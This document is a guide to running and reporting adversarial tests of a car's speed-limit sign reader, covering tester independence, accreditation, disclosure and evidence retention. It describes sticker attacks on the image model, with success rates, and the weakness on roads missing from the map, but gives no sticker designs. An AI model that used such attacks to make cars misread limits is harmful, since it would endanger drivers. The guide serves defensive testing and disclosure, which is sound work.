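| A new map provider, or a change to how the map check works | Replay and adaptive retest, with and without a limit on the map |
| A change to a function that exchanges data with the sign reader | Ordinary performance and the replay; more if either result changes |
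| Reports from the road of false limits despite the remedy | A search for the cause, followed by a retest that reproduces it |
| Evidence that other vehicles or variants have the same weakness | The replay and variants on each of them, then the adaptive retest after any new remedy |
| A published attack on this camera family, or attack stickers on sale | The feasibility rating, and an adaptive retest that includes the new attack |
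| An assumption behind an accepted risk stops being true, or its end date passes | The decision to accept the risk |
| A mistake in the retest, such as the wrong software version or an inactive map check | Every step that the mistake affected |

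## Who tests, who sees the report and how long it is kept

The engineers who built the sign reader know best where it might fail, but they also have the most to lose from a bad result. The report should therefore name who ran the tests and who judged the results, and state how independent each was of those engineers.

### Degrees of independence

*Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2026), a talk for the engineering company HORIBA MIRA, sets out degrees of independence for cybersecurity assessors, who judge whether the evidence for a product's security is good enough. At the lowest degree, the assessor is a different person from whoever produced the work. At the next, the assessor belongs to another team and reports to a different direct superior. At the highest, the assessor is independent of the whole department in management, resources and authority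 to release the product.

Wooderson proposes tying these degrees to cybersecurity assurance levels, the scale in the draft PAS 8475 for how rigorous cybersecurity work has to be. Engineers assign a level to each cybersecurity goal, and the requirements derived from that goal inherit its level. A component that serves several goals has to meet the highest of their levels.

| Assurance level | Assessment | Assessor |
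|---|---|---|
| 1 (basic) | Not required | None |
| 2 (intermediate) | Required | Someone from another team |
| 3 (advanced) | Required | Someone from another department |

This is one speaker's proposal, modelled on the rules for functional safety in ISO 26262. The draft of PAS 8475 uses the levels only for the content of the assessment and for how independently somebody reviews the decision to hold one. GlobalPlatform (2026) lists HORIBA MIRA among the laboratories in its introduction to the forum where Wooderson spoke, so the company could benefit from more demand for independent assessment. (The slides are dated 26 May 2025, but GlobalPlatform's *Cybersecurity Vehicle Forum* (2026) confirms that the forum took place a year later.)

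The proposal also covers only the people who judge the evidence. Under it, the sign reader's own developers could run every attack, as long as someone from another department assessed the results. That isn't enough for an adversarial test, because an assessor can't see the attacks nobody tried. A carmaker should apply the same degrees of independence to the testers.

The level also depends partly on the attack vector. Lightman explains in *Overview of PAS 8475* that assurance levels should rest on stable factors, since risk can change over time. A carmaker therefore can't lower the level by arguing that an attack takes more effort. But it could dispute the attack vector, such as whether a sticker on a road sign is a "physical" or an "adjacent" attack, which might determine how independent the assessor has to be.

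### In-house and outside testers

In-house testers can see the model and source code, start before the design is final, and repeat tests cheaply after every update. However, they may share the developers' assumptions about how the function could fail, and a serious finding could delay a release their own managers want.

Outside testers have less to lose from a bad result than the in-house team, but the carmaker still pays them and may choose a more lenient laboratory next time. The contract should make the fee independent of the result and forbid the carmaker from removing findings from the report. Outside testers also need time to learn the system. If they get less access than the in-house team, their failure to find an attack is weaker evidence that the system is secure.

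Wooderson lists three common objections to independent evaluation: it is slow and expensive, it is hard to extend to the many different systems in a car, and it requires control over who sees intellectual property. He also lists benefits, including comparable results from accredited laboratories and the chance to share costs along the supply chain. *The New Era for Automotive Cybersecurity*, a paper about certifying components through GlobalPlatform's scheme, adds that carmakers could reuse a certificate in different vehicles.

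Reuse answers the cost objection better for a security chip than for a sign reader, because the chip stays the same while the supplier may retrain the sign reader's model several times a year. The confidentiality objection is easier to meet, because the laboratory can test the model on the supplier's premises and leave without a copy.

A sensible compromise is for in-house testers to do the first search and outsiders to do the adaptive retest of any finding with a major or severe impact. Independence matters most at the retest, because by then the carmaker has paid for a remedy and wants to close the finding.

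### Competence

UN Regulation 155 requires approval authorities and technical services to have staff with cybersecurity skills and knowledge of automotive risk assessment. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union gives three standards as examples of that knowledge, none specifically about machine learning. A new edition of ISO 5112 covers the competence of people who audit a company's cybersecurity management system, but ISO states that it gives no guidance on cybersecurity assessments. Neither document sets out for carmakers what an adversarial tester should know.

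Since few people know both vehicle security and machine learning, a carmaker will usually need a team. For the sign reader, it should include:

- somebody who has developed attacks on image models, including attacks on defended ones
- somebody who can open a control unit and read the messages it sends
- a safety engineer who can judge what a false speed limit does to the car
- somebody who can plan the runs and calculate the uncertainty
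- a trained test driver

The specialists have to work together during the tests. A machine-learning specialist might report a high rate of misread frames without noticing that the control unit discards most of them, while a vehicle security specialist might give up on a sticker that would have worked after a better search for its pattern. The carmaker can check a team by seeing whether it finds a known weakness in an old software version. The report should describe the testers' relevant experience, since a job title such as "penetration tester" gives little information about it.

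### What accreditation requires of the report

ISO/IEC 17025 is the standard for the competence of testing laboratories, and an accredited laboratory is one that an accreditation body has checked against it. According to NATA's *General Accreditation Guidance* (2018), the 2017 edition includes requirements on impartiality and confidentiality. NIST's *ISO\IEC 17025 Crosswalk* (2018) lists what a report must contain. Much of the list is administrative, such as a unique identifier, dates, the method and the name of whoever authorised the report. Several items are more useful for an adversarial test:

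- The laboratory must identify information that the customer supplied, and add a disclaimer if it affects the results. If the carmaker supplied the checksum and the laboratory never read it from the car, the report has to make that clear.
- Opinions and interpretations must come from authorised staff, with their basis, and readers must be able to recognise them as opinions. The 21 successes in 60 runs are a result, whereas the feasibility rating is arguably an interpretation.
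- A correction after publication must identify the original report and what changed.
- The report must record additions to the method, deviations from it and exclusions, as PJLA's *Reporting Results* (2022) explains.

A laboratory that declares a pass also needs a decision rule for taking uncertainty into account. NATA notes that the laboratory must confirm the rule with the customer when it reviews the request. Before the first run of the sign reader's retest, an accredited laboratory would have had to settle whether the limit on lost accuracy applied to the measured drop or to the upper end of the interval.

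Every report must also state that the results relate only to the items tested. European Accreditation's *Question on Reporting* says that a serial number can't replace this statement and that the customer can't waive it.

Accreditation doesn't show that the testers searched hard enough for weaknesses, because a laboratory could meet every reporting requirement after trying only two adversarial stickers. The carmaker should also check that the accreditation covers adversarial testing, since a laboratory may be accredited only for something unrelated, such as electromagnetic tests.

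### Four versions of one report

A complete report contains a working attack, so most readers should receive a shorter version. Each version should give its readers enough detail to judge the claim but not enough to repeat the attack, unless repeating it is their job.

| Version | Withheld | What must remain |
|---|---|---|
| Full technical record, for the carmaker's security and safety teams | Nothing, but the carmaker restricts and logs access to the sticker designs | Everything needed to repeat the test |
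| Supplier extract | Stickers held back for the retest; other suppliers' confidential information | Conditions, recordings, the camera's readings, the success criterion, and the images the supplier may use for retraining |
| Authority file | Sticker designs and development steps, which the authority can inspect at the carmaker's premises | Method, results by session, control runs, ratings, limitations, remedy, retest and residual risk |
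| Public summary | Appearance, size and position of the stickers; how the testers developed them | Affected versions, effect on the car, number of runs and successes, general conditions, who tested, status, and what drivers should do |

The authority file may reach more readers than the carmaker expects, because Regulation 155 requires the authority to upload the approval and its supplementing documentation, in English, to DETA, a secure UN database. Authorities in other countries can study them there. The carmaker therefore has a good reason to keep the sticker designs out of the formal package, even though the authority must treat trade secrets as confidential.

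Each shorter version of the full record should state what the carmaker left out and why. It should also carry the record's finding number, software versions and status, so that nobody mistakes it for a separate finding. The carmaker can add a checksum of the full record to each shorter version, so that an investigator can confirm years later that the record hasn't been changed.

Wang and colleagues tested commercial cars and reported the results without identifying the cars. Other researchers can still judge the tests, but owners can't find out whether their own car is affected. A carmaker's public summary should therefore always name the affected models and versions.

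For the structure of the summary, the carmaker can borrow from security advisories. A table of contents from DIN, apparently for the disclosure standard ISO/IEC 29147, lists a description, impact, severity, remediation, credit and revision history. For the invented sign reader, the main text might read:

> Altering a speed-limit sign can make cars with software 4.2.0 adopt a higher limit. On a closed track in dry daylight, this worked in 21 of 60 runs. After the update to 4.3.0, the same alteration worked in none of 60 runs, but a new one worked in 9 of 60. The update gives less protection on roads whose limit is missing from the car's map. Drivers should continue to check the limit themselves. The carmaker's own testers ran the tests, and another department reviewed the results.

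The sentence about the map is the hardest to decide whether to publish, because an attacker could learn from it where to try. But the owner of an updated car could discover this anyway, and a driver who knows about it can take more care. It seems better to publish the general fact and withhold the new sticker.

### Findings from outside researchers

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a weakness privately, the manufacturer gets time to correct it, and the two agree on when to publish. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports and publishing information about remedies, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers the investigation and correction in between.

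Both standards are under revision. ISO confirmed the 2018 edition of 29147 in 2024, but ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI 29147*, an entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute, records a new project from October 2025. The comment period for a working draft of 30111 closed in February 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC WD 30111*. IEC (2019) says the current edition of 30111 applies to vendors, whereas ISO says the draft applies to anyone who handles vulnerabilities. That could include an organisation that passes reports between researchers and carmakers.

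Carmakers' reporting channels differ:

- Tesla's *Product Security* page gives an email address for vehicle findings and promises no legal action against researchers who follow its guidelines. Tesla may forward details to another affected company without further discussion with the researcher.
- BMW Group runs a separate bug bounty programme for vehicles, which pays for valid reports.
- Kia America pays no bounties, accepts reports only about vehicles in the United States, and sends safety-related reports to a different channel.

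An altered sign is both a security and a safety problem, so a researcher could reasonably report it through either of Kia's channels. The teams that run those channels therefore need to forward such reports to each other.

If a carmaker doesn't respond, a researcher can turn to the Automotive Security Research Group (ASRG), which accepts anonymous reports and promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow its policy. Anyone can also submit information to Auto-ISAC, the industry's centre for sharing information about threats. Its members account for more than 99% of light-duty vehicles on North American roads (Shokouhi, 2025, *Auto-ISAC Partners with Google Cloud*), so it is useful for warning other carmakers that use the same camera. However, Auto-ISAC says it is "not a coordinated disclosure or bounty-based organization", so somebody still has to report the weakness to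 the manufacturer.

When an outside researcher reports an attack, the carmaker should give the report a finding number and ask for the software version, the conditions and the number of attempts, including failures. Its testers then reproduce the attack with control runs, and the finding goes through the same rating, remedy and retest as one of their own. The feasibility rating needs particular attention because someone outside the company now has a working attack. The carmaker should tell the researcher the outcome, even if it decides to change nothing.

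Companies sometimes reject reports of weaknesses in AI models that they might accept for ordinary software. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Five policies mentioned adversarial examples, and four of those accepted reports of them. Vendors gave several reasons for excluding AI weaknesses, including that the behaviour was expected, the security impact was too small, the results could not be reproduced consistently, or no patch was possible.

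The sample didn't consist of carmakers, but the third reason would be a problem for the sign reader. An engineer who twice tries a sticker that works in 35% of runs may well see no effect. Even a policy that welcomes such reports can exclude them by accident. Piao and colleagues quote Microsoft's description of adversarial inputs as producing a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output". Taken literally, that would exclude this sticker. A carmaker's policy should state that altered signs and indirect prompt injection are in scope, and that an attack needn't work every time.

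### Why a model weakness may have no identifier

Security teams track ordinary flaws by their numbers in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. This works best when a flaw exists in certain versions of a product and a patch removes it. The missing map check in version 4.2.0 fits that pattern fairly well, but the model's tendency to misread altered signs doesn't. That tendency varies with the sticker and the light, may exist in other companies' models, and became weaker in 4.3.0 without disappearing.

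Databases designed for AI don't fully solve this. AVID, an open database of AI vulnerabilities, assigns its own identifiers, but according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), it focuses on the development phase and doesn't currently cover systems in operation. The paper counts 40 public vulnerability entries, all from 2022 and 2023.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that they collect different information, with forms ranging from 7 fields to 53. Most collect the model's name but have no standard field for its version. Longpre and colleagues also built a form that produces one machine-readable report for several recipients. The form is meant for AI in general, so a carmaker would have to add fields for the vehicle, the camera and the driving conditions.

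Until a suitable identifier exists, the carmaker can use its own finding number along with the model's checksum and the NIST identifier for the class of attack. If only part of the finding has a CVE number, the report should state which part. Otherwise, a reader may assume that a patch for the missing map check also fixed the model.

### How long to keep the evidence

Under Regulation 155, the authority must keep the formal documentation package for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends. The manufacturer must keep any material it opened for inspection at the time of approval for the same period. If production of the car with the sign reader ended in June 2034, both would have to keep their material until at least June 2044.

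This duty doesn't clearly cover recordings that the manufacturer never opened for inspection, or retests carried out after approval. Some cars will still be on the road when the ten years end, and under the regulation, the manufacturer is expected to continue managing cybersecurity until no vehicle of the type remains in use. The manufacturer should therefore keep all the evidence for a finding for at least the same ten years, and longer if many cars are still in use.

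The regulation doesn't list what somebody would need to repeat an adversarial test. For the sign reader, a reasonable archive would contain the following:

| What to keep | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Model weights (the values the model learned in training) for every tested version, with the software that runs them | The supplier closes or deletes old versions |
| Test images, the track's map data, and the training data or a contractual right to obtain it | Copies lose their labels, or the supplier replaces the data |
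| The adversarial and plain stickers, their print files, colour measurements, and details of the printer and materials | Stickers fade, and a new printer produces different colours |
| Cameras and control units with the old software, including spares | Parts fail, and the update system refuses to install old versions |
| Raw logs and video, with checksums and the software to read them | Nobody can open the file format |
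| Versions and settings of the attack tools and the simulator, with random seeds | A licence expires, or a new version gives different results |

Ten years later, it may be impossible to make a sticker identical to the original. The original testers should therefore measure its colours before storing it in the dark, so that a later team can tell whether it has changed. They can also ask a colleague who wasn't involved to repeat a few runs using only the archive. Doing this in the first month can reveal a missing password or undocumented setting while it is still easy to correct, which may no longer be possible in 2040.

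A voice assistant that runs on another company's servers is harder to preserve because the carmaker usually can't keep a copy of the model. The carmaker can keep the complete conversations and the testers' session records, but it should note that the test may be impossible to repeat after the operator retires that version.

Recordings from driver monitoring or public roads may contain personal data, and Regulation 155 doesn't override privacy law. The carmaker should decide at the start which recordings it needs and blur faces where this doesn't affect the evidence. The archive also holds everything someone would need to repeat the attack, so the carmaker should encrypt the sticker designs and the model weights, and keep the keys for as long as it keeps the files.
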